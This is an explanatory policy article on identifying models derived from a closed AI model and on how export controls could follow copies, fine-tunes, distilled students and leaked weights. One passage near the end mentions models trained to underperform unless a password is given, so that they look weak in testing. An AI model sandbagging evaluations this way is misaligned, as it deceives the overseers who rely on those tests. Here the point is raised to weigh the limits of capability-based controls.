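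The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 published models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of Llama 2's descendants had trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as Llama 2. F's extra training was a third of a percent of P's, so the test should easily link F to P. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, was related to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

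A second version of the test compares how the units respond to sample text. It works across different architectures, but its p-values are only approximate. Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method that compares two models using only their weights, without sample text. In most language models, each block adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. The method multiplies each block's output and input tables together, subtracts a pattern that all such models develop in training, and compares what is left in the two models. Thakur and Khoury tested it on 45 pairs of small models with about 30 million weights each. All 21 fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or adapter-merged descendants scored higher than the 24 other models, which included distilled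 students.

P is about 30,000 times larger than those models. The method also sets its cutoff at the highest score among models known to be unrelated, so the false-positive rate it can guarantee depends on how many unrelated models the examiner has. With seven, it can guarantee only that the rate is at most one in eight, even if it makes no mistakes in practice.

Both methods show that two models share an ancestor, but not which one came from the other. This is a problem for K, the closed model that a company built from the published model O, because any other company's fine-tuned version of O would also test as related to K, even if its maker never had K. It hardly matters for P, whose developer trained it from scratch and never released the weights.

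*Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a way to find the parent in a family of models. The examiner subtracts one model's weights from each of the others'. If that model is the parent, the differences point in nearly unrelated directions, because each child was trained separately. If it is a child, every difference includes that child's own changes in reverse. When the children's changes are equally large and at right angles to each other, the cosine between two children's differences is 0 measured from the parent and 0.5 measured from a third child.

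For a merged model, the question is how much came from each parent. The tool in *modelDNA* estimated the proportions in one published merge to within 1.1 percentage points. With that accuracy, it would identify a blend of 99 percent K and 1 percent O as nearly all K, but it could not reliably tell 1 percent of O from none.

All these tests require someone to have both sets of weights. P's developer won't send P to a foreign court, and F's maker won't want to send F to P's developer. A neutral laboratory could hold both, perhaps without needing either file in full. The *modelDNA* tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, whereas the full file for a model with 7 billion weights is 15 gigabytes. At 16 bits per weight, 300 megabytes would hold 150 million of P's weights, or 0.015 percent. Entry 4E091 set no minimum quantity, so sending even that sample abroad would presumably have required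 a license.

An adapter is easier to test. The examiner can attach A to P and see whether it improves P's answers in the way its maker advertises. A would probably worsen the answers of an unrelated model with tables of the same size.

### Asking the suspect questions

F's maker might keep F on its own servers and sell only its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. The examiner sends the same short random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated *control* models, then counts how often the suspect's first token matches each other model's. The examiner concludes that the suspect came from the possible parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with any control.

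The evaluation covered more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test caught 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were true derivatives. Using more prompts caught more derivatives but also flagged more unrelated models. At 3,000 prompts, the result would be statistically significant if a model agreed with P 34 percent of the time and with the closest control 30 percent of the time. Two models trained on similar text could easily show a gap that large even if neither came from the other.

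The results depend heavily on the control models used for comparison. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls for their more varied set of models, fewer than 10 percent of the flags were correct. An official investigating a medical model would need other medical models as controls. Precision was close to 100 percent when the examiner named one suspected parent in advance, as an export official investigating copies of P would do.

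Similar answers are still weaker evidence than similar weights. Zhu and colleagues measured how far several models' answers were from Llama 2's. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on computer code, gave answers farther from Llama 2's than did two models that weren't derived from Llama 2.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of the parent's training data. A model remembers the examples it saw last slightly better than earlier ones, so the examiner takes a sample of the parent's training examples and checks whether the suspect model predicts the later ones better. Because developers usually shuffle their data randomly, an unrelated model could match the order only by luck.

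The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. At a correlation of 0.01, reaching a p-value of 10^-8 takes about 315,000 examples. The researchers reached that level for all but six of the 41 fine-tuned models they tested. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for one family of models and 5 million for the other. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, 5 million tokens cost $50. The test also works, though less efficiently, when the suspect model returns text without probabilities.

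The test's false-positive rate is exact as long as the developer shuffled the data. The main drawback is that the developer has to reveal the secret data order to someone. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses a related signal to reconstruct a family tree of models. Fine-tuning makes a parent model better at predicting the data it was tuned on, and a child model usually keeps some of that improvement. This could help an official trace models made from F, although *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) points out that dishonest makers are unlikely to disclose their fine-tuning data.

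### Secret strings in the parent

P's developer could also give P a *fingerprint* in advance. In one kind, which Zhu and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. The examiner later gives a suspect model the beginning of the string and checks whether it produces the rest. If the rest is eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, an unrelated model would produce it by chance about once in 10^37 attempts, so a match is practically conclusive.

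A failure to match proves much less than a match, because further changes to a model weaken many of these tests. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 review that found no scheme for marking weights that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. A negative result should therefore rarely clear a suspect by itself. The developer also has to add the fingerprint before the theft, and the string can't be reused once it is revealed in court, so planting several would help.

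S would probably not inherit the fingerprint, because P's ordinary answers would not contain the secret string.

### Traces of a teacher in its student

The weight tests can't connect S to P because S started from its own random weights. Zhu et al. and Thakur and Khoury both classify such a student as unrelated to its teacher. To connect the two models, the examiner needs evidence that S learned from P's text.

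Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a *watermark* in a teacher model's answers can provide evidence that a student model was trained on them. Before the teacher chooses each token, a secret key and the preceding two tokens determine a "green" quarter of the vocabulary, and the watermarking program makes those tokens more likely, which readers don't notice. A student trained on the text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens in the same contexts.

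An unrelated model should choose green tokens 25 percent of the time. If the examiner scores 225,000 tokens, as Sander and colleagues did, the expected number of green ones is 56,250, with a standard deviation of about 205. A p-value of 10^-5 requires roughly 880 more green tokens than expected, so a rise from 25 to 25.4 percent is enough. The examiner has to avoid counting repeated passages, because when the researchers left them in, the test wrongly flagged models that had never seen watermarked text.

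In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on about 14 million tokens, varying the share of watermarked text. With access to the model's probabilities, they detected the watermark at a p-value below 10^-5 when 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. With access only to the model's answers, they needed about 10 percent. Both figures assume that the examiner did not know which text the model had trained on.

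T's maker fine-tuned a published model on 10 million tokens of P's answers, which is very close to this experiment. The watermark would probably identify T, although Technical Note 3 left T out. S got 30 percent of its training data from P, well above both thresholds, but Sander and colleagues tested fine-tuning, not a long training run from random weights.

Later work has improved detection. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes tests on 1,200 students with 24 architectures. With a watermark based on three-token sequences and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, its method detected 45 percent of the students, compared with 1.3 percent for the older approach. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), Xu, Robey and colleagues have the teacher favor the tokens that should leave the strongest trace in a student trained on them. Their method worked on mathematics, dialogue and code, even when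 the student's architecture was unknown.

If P's developer never used a watermark, the examiner can compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much better the suspect predicts each possible teacher's text than its earlier version does. They trained 24 students and kept the 19 that outperformed their starting models. The method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Using the suspect's predictions alone picked the right teacher for only two of the 19, worse than guessing, because some teachers' text is easier to predict.

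This method suits T because its published parent is the earlier version. S has no earlier version unless its maker saved one or released a similar model before it. Rawat and colleagues also assumed that a model had a single teacher and was trained on that teacher's text at the last stage. S had a single teacher but was not trained on its text at the last stage.

Another approach is to train comparison models. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some student models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. In a preliminary study, the test identified every distilled model at a false-positive rate of 2 percent. If the examiner simply ranks the suspect among the independent models, reaching that rate takes at least 49 of them. Those 49 fine-tuning runs would cost about $1,500 for T and $1.6 billion for S.

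W shows the limits of all these methods. If P's answers on the web carry a watermark, W may pick up a trace of it, and a test that flagged W would be statistically correct even though W's maker had done nothing wrong. The strength of the trace alone doesn't show how much watermarked text the maker used, because it also depends on how the maker trained the model. No test described here could tell 30 percent of S's training from 8 percent, or unpublished text from published text, and Technical Note 3 depended on both distinctions.

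P's developer could reduce the problem by giving each customer a separate key. A strong trace of one customer's key would point to that account, because text from the open web would carry a mixture of keys. But if the examiner had to check ten million keys, a match would need a p-value of about 10^-9 or lower to keep the chance of any false match near 1 percent.

| Model | Best technical evidence | What it leaves open |
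|---|---|---|
| Q | Comparison with P's weights | Almost nothing, if the examiner has the file |
| F | Comparison with P's weights, or P's training order if F is only online | Very little in most cases |
| T | Watermark, or comparison with its published parent | Who gave the maker P's answers |
| S | Watermark in P's answers | How much text S's maker used, and whether anyone had published it |
| S2 | Possibly a very faint watermark passed on through S | Whether any trace survives a second student |
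| W | Possibly a faint watermark from web pages | Whether the maker did anything except collect public text |

### Screening a thousand models

Suppose an agency screens 1,000 models, 20 of which derive from P. Its test catches 90 percent of the derivatives, or 18, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 980 models, or about 20. Slightly more than half of the flagged models therefore do not derive from P, although the test classifies about 98 percent of the 1,000 models correctly.

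American civil cases usually require a party to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A flag from this screening has a 48 percent chance of being correct, so it would fall just short of that standard by itself.

The next table applies error rates from the studies to the same 1,000 models. Because the studies tested different kinds of derivative, the table is a better guide to the effect of the threshold than to which test is best.

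| Test | Derivatives caught | Innocent models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 18 | 20 | 48% |
| *Watermark Basins*, 5 percent false positives | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| *Watermark Basins*, 0.1 percent false positives | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, p-value of 10^-8 | 17 | 0 | Nearly 100% |

Tests for fine-tuned copies are powerful enough that a strict threshold misses few of them. Tests for distilled models are weaker, so the agency has to choose between missing half of those models and accusing many innocent companies.

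The share of derivatives in the pool matters as much as the test's accuracy. In the larger set of models that Nikolić and colleagues used, about 72 percent were derivatives, so about 99 percent of the flags from the test in the example would be correct. An agency can raise the share by using other evidence to narrow the pool first. If it narrowed the 1,000 models to 40 that still included all 20 derivatives, the test would catch 18 of them, with less than a 50 percent chance of flagging any of the 20 innocent models.

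A second test on the flagged models should use different evidence from the first. If the first compared answers, for example, the second could examine training order. If the tests' errors were independent, the second would clear nearly all 20 wrongly flagged models, but a model that resembles P because it trained on similar data may well be flagged by both.

### Records, declarations and access logs

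Training records can provide evidence that tests can't. A complete record includes the training data in the order it was used and copies of the model saved at intervals. An examiner can restart from one saved copy, rerun the next stretch of training and check whether the result is close to the next copy. Rerunning 1 percent of S's training would cost about $330,000. Saved copies from the start of training would also show whether S began from random numbers or from P's weights.

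A record of S's data could still label P's answers as something else. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method could check this because it also works on text. They looked for short phrases that a parent model had memorized and tested whether more of them came from late in its training. Using text straight from the parent, they needed millions of tokens for a convincing result. The test was weaker on text from a model that had been trained further, as P certainly had, but S's maker collected ten trillion tokens, so the examiner would have plenty of text. A more sensitive version can work with a few hundred tokens, but it requires repeating the last part of the parent's training several times. Repeating the last 2 percent of P's training would cost about $10 million each time.

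Declarations, such as the certificates for weights suggested earlier, are much cheaper. They could also list any unpublished model outputs used to make the product. A false statement would itself be an offense, which may be easier to prove than the export violation behind it. But even honest declarations can contain mistakes. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10^-60) that a widely used research model had trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation stated.

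P's developer has access logs of who bought answers and how many. Logs also make the tests stronger. When Sander and colleagues knew which watermarked text the student's maker had received, they detected it with a p-value below 10^-30, even when it made up only 1 percent of the student's training data. They got similarly strong results without a watermark when they had the exact text and the student's probabilities. Storing everything S's maker bought would cost little, but customers may object to a developer keeping their conversations. Logs also won't identify a buyer who used false names or a broker.

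### A presumption the developer can rebut

A foreign maker has little reason to hand over its records, so the law could presume that its model derives from P until the maker hands them over. The nuclear suppliers' 20-year presumption could not be rebutted, but here the screening example suggests that about half the companies affected might be innocent. They need an affordable way to rebut the presumption.

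For F, a strong result from a weight comparison or the training-order test should be enough to trigger the presumption. A maker with an independent model could rebut it by letting a neutral laboratory compare the model's weights with P's, even if the maker had lost its training records. For S, a watermark flag should not be enough, because W might produce the same flag. The agency should also need evidence of access, such as logs linking the maker to large purchases of P's answers. The maker could then rebut the presumption by producing its data records or showing that the text was on public websites before its training began.

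The agency would also have to decide what happens while the dispute is open. Banning sales immediately would let P's developer easily hurt a competitor by accusing it. It is fairer to demand records by a deadline and impose restrictions only if the maker refuses or the records fail a check. Small companies may not have kept old records, so this requirement should apply only to models whose training starts after the rule takes effect.

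S2's maker is in the worst position because it can show that it trained on S's text, but S's maker holds the evidence about whether S learned from P. S's maker may be in another country and has a strong incentive to hide that evidence. The presumption could reasonably apply to S2 only after the agency had established S's origin and published its finding, so that buyers of S's text would know.

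## Where inheritance should stop

Even an official who could prove every link from P to S2 would have to decide how many should matter. Existing law offers several cut-offs. The direct-product rules usually stop after one step, the de minimis rule stops at a share of the product's value, and the nuclear suppliers' presumption lapsed after an agreed period. Only the ten percent test in the January 2025 rule was written for AI models. The right cut-off depends on the purpose of controlling P and on how much ordinary AI development the control would disrupt.

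### The argument for inheritance

The argument has three premises:

1. The control on P exists to deny certain people an ability, such as expert help with making a nerve agent.
2. Models derived from P keep most of that ability.
3. Anyone with access to P can make such a model for far less than P cost.

If all three are true, a control limited to P's own file stops only people who are unwilling to spend an afternoon altering it.

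In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had another aim besides the one in the first premise. It wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the weights spread around the world. It sized the chip allowances for approved foreign data center operators so that the operators would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the most advanced developers. If the aim is a head start, a derivative of P matters only while the head start lasts, so inheritance can have an end date. An end date makes little sense for keeping nerve agents away from terrorists, because the chemistry will be just as dangerous in ten years.

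The second premise is true of Q and usually of F, but a developer can also make it false on purpose. Suppose P's developer removes the model's knowledge of chemical weapons to sell a safer version abroad, much as Nvidia designed slower chips for China after the 2022 chip controls. Under 4E091, the safer version would have kept P's count of 3×10^26 operations, so removing that knowledge would not have eased the licensing requirements. A control based purely on descent therefore gives developers no reason to make safer derivatives.

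Defenders of inheritance can reply that such removal may not last. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models from which certain facts had supposedly been erased and fine-tuned them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the rest. A developer should therefore be able to get a safer version released from the control, but only after independent testers have tried and failed to restore what was removed.

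The third premise is true of copies but weaker for student models, because few of the people the control is meant to stop could afford the $133 million that S would cost.

Who has access also matters. According to the Bureau, only a closed model's developer, those who negotiate with the developer, and thieves can use its weights. A license can require a lawful recipient to keep every altered copy under P's conditions, without any general rule on inheritance. A thief who ignored the control on P will ignore one on Q. Inheritance mainly affects third parties, such as a reseller who buys Q, a cloud company asked to host a stolen F, or a bank that installs B. They signed nothing with P's developer, and they have businesses to lose. A stolen model is worth much less if no large company will run it, so inheritance is still useful, though it affects a smaller group than the argument suggests.

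### The argument against inheritance

Opponents start from different premises:

1. A derivative that inherits P's status becomes a parent in turn, so the control passes down without limit.
2. Developers train on web text, and AI models write a growing share of it.
3. Most developers can't find out which models wrote that text, or what those models had learned from.

If so, inheritance would soon cover nearly every new model, including those whose makers never wanted to copy P.

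The first premise describes a badly drafted rule, and any of the cut-offs below would make it false. An endless chain is also less alarming for weights than for text. However many people fine-tune one another's versions of P, the first of them must have obtained P's file, whereas P's text can reach W without anyone obtaining that file.

The third premise has the same weakness. An examiner with two sets of weights can usually tell whether one descends from the other, but identifying the teachers of a model trained on text is much harder. The second premise depends on numbers.

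### How much of the web AI models have written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text on the web was generated or edited by a model. The estimates come from running automatic detectors of AI writing on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web, taken between 2019 and August 2026, and correcting for the detectors' errors. In the latest snapshot, about 24 percent of pages contained such text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. It was 11.6 percent on the most widely linked sites and 27.5 percent on the least linked.

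Other counts vary with what the researchers measured. A draft Pew Research Center article, using one of the same detectors, found signs of AI writing on 9 percent of English-language pages in June 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from the correction for errors and from how much AI editing a page needs to be counted. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* puts the share at 35 percent among pages in the July snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry any date. Jonas Dolezal and colleagues classified about 35 percent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to their study's abstract, reprinted in Price (2026), *New Research*.

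Growth may not continue at the recent rate. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Graphite, a company that works on search rankings, found people and AI models writing roughly equal numbers of new articles, after models had briefly been ahead. The article also cites a 2022 Europol report's forecast that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, which was far too high. If a third to a half of new pages involve AI, the share of all pages should move toward that range, not toward 100 percent.

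As a rough estimate, suppose W is the same size as S and trains on 33 trillion tokens of web text. If P generated only one in a million of those tokens, W would train on 33 million tokens of P's text, three times as many as T's maker deliberately collected. A rule that covered any model with some of P's text in its training data would therefore cover W and almost every other large model trained on recent web pages.

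A ten percent limit is less harsh, but it might not protect W by itself. If AI models wrote 24 percent of W's training text, a single model would reach the limit by writing 42 percent of that AI text. A very popular chatbot might have come close, because the January 2025 rule treated a model's fine-tuned variants as one model. If the AI share of the web rose to 40 percent, the chatbot would need to have written only a quarter of the AI text. These estimates are on the high side, because many of the pages contain only some AI text and developers filter what they collect. W was safe under the January 2025 rule mainly because the rule ignored published text, rather than because of the percentage.

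The Chinese company DeepSeek described a real model like W. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It adds that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose in the last phase of that training.

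OpenAI and US agencies accuse DeepSeek of deliberately distilling American models. DeepSeek's explanation, that it picked up ChatGPT's answers from web pages, is plausible, because any developer that collected web pages at that time would have collected some of those answers. But a company that had bought the answers could offer the same explanation. An outsider who found traces of OpenAI's models in DeepSeek-V3 could not tell from the traces which account was true.

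A model also picks up different things from the web than S got from P. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to shape the style and conventions of later ones, and no export control needs to prevent that. S's maker, by contrast, bought ten trillion tokens of P's output and could choose the questions P answered.

Inheritance through weights survives the objection, then, and inheritance through text does not unless something limits it.

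### Seven possible limits

Each row of the next table adds one limit to a control that covers every model made from P's weights or trained on P's text. P stays closed in every row. A model counts as wrongly covered if its maker did not copy P and could not reasonably have avoided P's text.

| Limit | Models still covered | Main mistakes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation | Q, F, A, S, W, and the copy of Q inside B | Covers W; misses any copy made from a copy | The full family tree |
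| Ten percent of training, with shares multiplied down the line | Q, F, B, S; A if counted together with P | Misses S if its maker used 8 percent; might cover W | Training records and operation counts for every ancestor |
| Expiry two years after P's release | All seven at first, then none | Covers W at first; later frees Q even if it is still dangerous | A date, and proof of descent before it |
| Similarity to P and proven access | Q, F, B, S; A if an examiner can run it with P | Covers P's customers who built a similar model independently; misses buyers who used brokers | Both models and the developer's access logs |
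| The maker's knowledge | Q, F, A, B, S; S2 if its maker knew about S | May cover a W whose maker studied its data; misses makers who can plead ignorance | Messages, contracts and purchase records |
| Publication | Q, F, A, B, S, S2 | Covers an S2 whose maker had no idea; misses makers who post the text first | Dated copies of the text or weights |
| An equally capable open model | All seven until one exists, then none | Covers W at first; may free a model with one rare and dangerous skill | Test results for P and the best open models |

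Counting generations gives the worst results. Someone who wanted to copy P could quantize it and then fine-tune the quantized copy, and the second model would be free of the controls after a few extra minutes of work. W would still be covered as a first-generation model because it learned directly from P's own web pages, even though its developer wasn't trying to copy P.

A limit based on P's share makes more sense for text than for weights. F owes 99.7 percent of its training operations to P. To bring that below ten percent, its maker would have to add nine times as much training as P received, at a cost of about $4.5 billion. By then the maker would practically have trained its own model. Hardly anyone would escape the controls this way, so the limit would have little effect. For students, a maker could get under a share limit by diluting P's text with cheap web text. A limit on the quantity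 of P's text would prevent this, since adding other text doesn't reduce that quantity.

An expiry date is the easiest limit to apply because nobody has to investigate a model's ancestry after that date. The period has to start with the original model, P. If it restarted with each derivative, a company could still be under the control ten years later because it had fine-tuned a fine-tuned copy. A two-year limit suits a control meant to preserve a head start, but not one aimed at permanent dangers, unless freely available models have caught up by then.

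Under American copyright law, courts infer copying from similarity and access together. Requiring both here would protect W, whose maker had no account with P's developer. But access has to mean something more substantial than having an account, because engineers at most AI companies use other companies' chatbots, and a test that counted any account would not distinguish those companies from S's maker.

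A knowledge test could cover every developer who uses recent web data. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and an official can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. About a quarter of all web pages contain model-written text, so these developers are aware of a high probability that some of their data came from controlled models. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged this in writing. A rule that treated such a statement as an admission would give other companies a reason to stop checking their data. The test should instead be whether the developer knew it was using a large amount of *unpublished* text from a controlled model.

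An open model that matches P makes the controls on P and all its derivatives pointless. But the January 2025 rule judged a match by average performance on widely used tests. An open model could match P on average while P remained far better at designing proteins, for example, and the rule would then lift the control on the skill that mattered most. Tests of specific dangerous abilities would cost more but fit the purpose better.

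The limits work better together. A control could follow P's weights through every generation and any amount of fine-tuning, until P's developer publishes them or an open model matches P's dangerous abilities. Q and F would stay covered, and so would Q inside B. Nothing in A is usable without P, so the control on end users is enough for it.

The control could apply to a student only if its maker knowingly trained it on more than, say, 100 billion tokens of unpublished text from P within two years of P's release, and the student performs nearly as well as P on the same tests. That much text would cost $1 million at $10 per million tokens. S would be covered even if P's text were only 8 percent of its training data. T would not be covered, because its maker used only 10 million tokens. S2 would be covered only if its maker knew that S was a student of P. W would not be covered at any size.

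Under this version, a company could still stay below the limit by splitting its purchases among shell companies, and the 100 billion figure is arbitrary. A lower figure would cover more companies that copy P, but also more honest customers who use P to prepare training data for small business models, although the ability test would exempt most of those customers.

### Published, leaked and stolen weights

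If P's developer posts the weights for anyone to download, the EAR stop applying to them. Under the January 2025 rule, the developer needed a license to send the unpublished weights to a single hospital in Brazil but could publish them for the whole world without one. The Bureau accepted this because it judged that "for now" the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It mentioned small research groups that study safety and small companies that had used open models to build leading translation programs.

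Publishing P would have freed nearly the whole family from control. Q, A and B would have been free, and so would F, because its extra 10^24 operations were far below the limit on further training for models derived from published ones. S would also have been free, because its count would no longer have included P's training. S2's count would have fallen to about 6×10^25, well below the threshold. Only a closed derivative with a great deal of private training would have stayed under control. Publication would not excuse an earlier unlicensed export.

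The definition of "published" is quite broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that copyright protection does not count as a restriction on further dissemination, so a developer could keep its copyright in the weights and still publish them. The eCFR text also includes paid subscriptions that anyone can buy. A release to approved researchers only would presumably not qualify.

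In the same 2016 document, one commenter objected that the definition did not seem to cover information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". The Bureau agreed and replied that other laws and regulations address such cases. Other commenters warned that internet posting was a loophole open to deliberate abuse, because a site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time online. The Bureau answered that technology published in the ways the section describes is not subject to the EAR.

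The most natural reading is that a thief who posts P on an open website ends the export control on it. The thief could go to prison for stealing trade secrets or breaking into a computer, and sending the file to an accomplice abroad before posting it would have been an unlicensed export. But someone abroad who later downloaded P, fine-tuned it and sold the result would probably violate no export rule.

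The January 2025 rule exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, so the effects would have spread to models that nobody had stolen. Suppose a competitor's closed model took 2×10^26 operations to train, and matching P with published methods would take 2.5×10^26. Once P was online, the competitor's model would be exempt too, so publishing one stolen model could lift controls from much of an industry.

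Leaks of this kind have already happened. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Within another week a programmer had released free software that ran a 4-bit version on a laptop. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a quantized copy of a Mistral model, which users called Miqu. Others converted it back to higher precision, fine-tuned it and merged it with other models.

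The Miqu leak raises a further problem, because the leaked file was a copy like Q. If a thief posted Q and kept P's full-precision file, anyone could download a model nearly as good as P, but P itself would remain unpublished. The exemption for models derived from published ones would not cover P, because P is Q's parent. P's status would depend on whether an official thought that matching Q would take more operations than P had used.

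Lawmakers have handled leaks of other kinds of information differently. Classified information stays classified after a leak. In 2015 the State Department proposed that technical data on weapons should not count as public if someone had posted it without government permission. The Bureau reports receiving thirty comments against that provision, although it was in the State Department's proposal, not the Bureau's. Critics mainly worried that people would have to find out whether the government had authorized a public web page before they could safely share it. The State Department left the provision out of the definitions it issued in 2016.

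The EAR's rule that gun-making files stay controlled after publication is a useful precedent for weights. An injunction had delayed part of the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) told exporters that it had taken full effect on May 26 of that year and that they should apply to the bureau for licenses for such files. Under a separate rule, the bureau treats posting encryption source code on a website that people abroad can reach as an export, unless the person who posts it takes adequate precautions or meets extra conditions for public code.

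Either provision could serve as a model for weights that someone posts without the owner's consent. The gun rule also shows the limits of this approach. In 2013, people downloaded the files for the first well-known printed pistol more than 100,000 times in two days before the US government ordered the files removed. The government can make websites based in the United States comply, but copies elsewhere stay available.

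Export controls on stolen weights would still be worth keeping for a limited time. A laboratory that steals P has a reason to post it under a false name, since publication would make the laboratory's own F legal to sell worldwide. A rule that posting stolen weights does not count as publication would remove that reason, and would keep large cloud companies from hosting F for customers in arms-embargoed countries. But a student who downloads an unfamiliar file should not become an offender, and researchers who study a leaked model may help defend against it. The rule could therefore apply only to people who know the weights are stolen and who sell or host them, and it could end after a year or two, because by then either the copies are everywhere or the model is out of date.

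### Ability, openness and wider controls

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds based on training operations were shortsighted and likely to fail. The link between computing and risk is uncertain, and methods applied after the main training can improve a model with little extra computing. She was writing about thresholds in general, but her argument also applies to derivatives, because the January 2025 rule applied inheritance by adding up operations.

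A control based only on tested ability would cover Q, F and S as long as they were still dangerous. It would also cover W if W were equally capable, and the control's defenders would consider that correct. It would not cover a version of P from which the developer had really removed the dangerous knowledge.

Controlling models by their tested capability has two serious difficulties. First, researchers have trained models to answer poorly unless the prompt contains a password, so a maker could submit a model that seems weak and unlock it after export. To detect this, testers would need the weights and permission to fine-tune the model, and they could still miss something. Second, however capable a model is, the EAR apply only if it has some American connection, usually its origin.

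Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, suggest using training compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination. Descent could serve the same purpose. A model made from P would be controlled until its maker showed, through independent tests, that it lacked P's dangerous abilities. This would reward makers of safer derivatives and limit expensive testing to models derived from P.

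Advocates of open models want the control to stop earlier. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, because models fit on a thumb drive and spies are good at stealing them, and that it would mostly deny them to allies, universities and small companies. On this view, a control on P's derivatives burdens the people who obey it, and there should be no limit on private training of published models.

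The point about theft is fair, and Q's half terabyte would fit on some thumb drives. But the Bureau judged in 2025 that developers held the most advanced closed weights closely, and even imperfect secrecy delays people who have no spies. Meta also benefited when others built on its models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

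Others want controls to go further. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would ban the export of American AI technology to China and the import of Chinese AI technology, with no minimum amount of training. An American company could not send China Q, F or even W, and officials would not have to trace which model another came from. The burden would fall largely on harmless trade. American developers who build on open Chinese models could face penalties for downloading them. Much of the ban would not apply to a foreign company that trained S abroad, because the bill mainly covers what Americans and their companies do.

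Applying existing controls to model outputs, as Just Security argues for, would widen the law's reach in another way. It would help against a user who asks P about missile parts but would do little about S, because S's maker can train it on uncontrolled answers.
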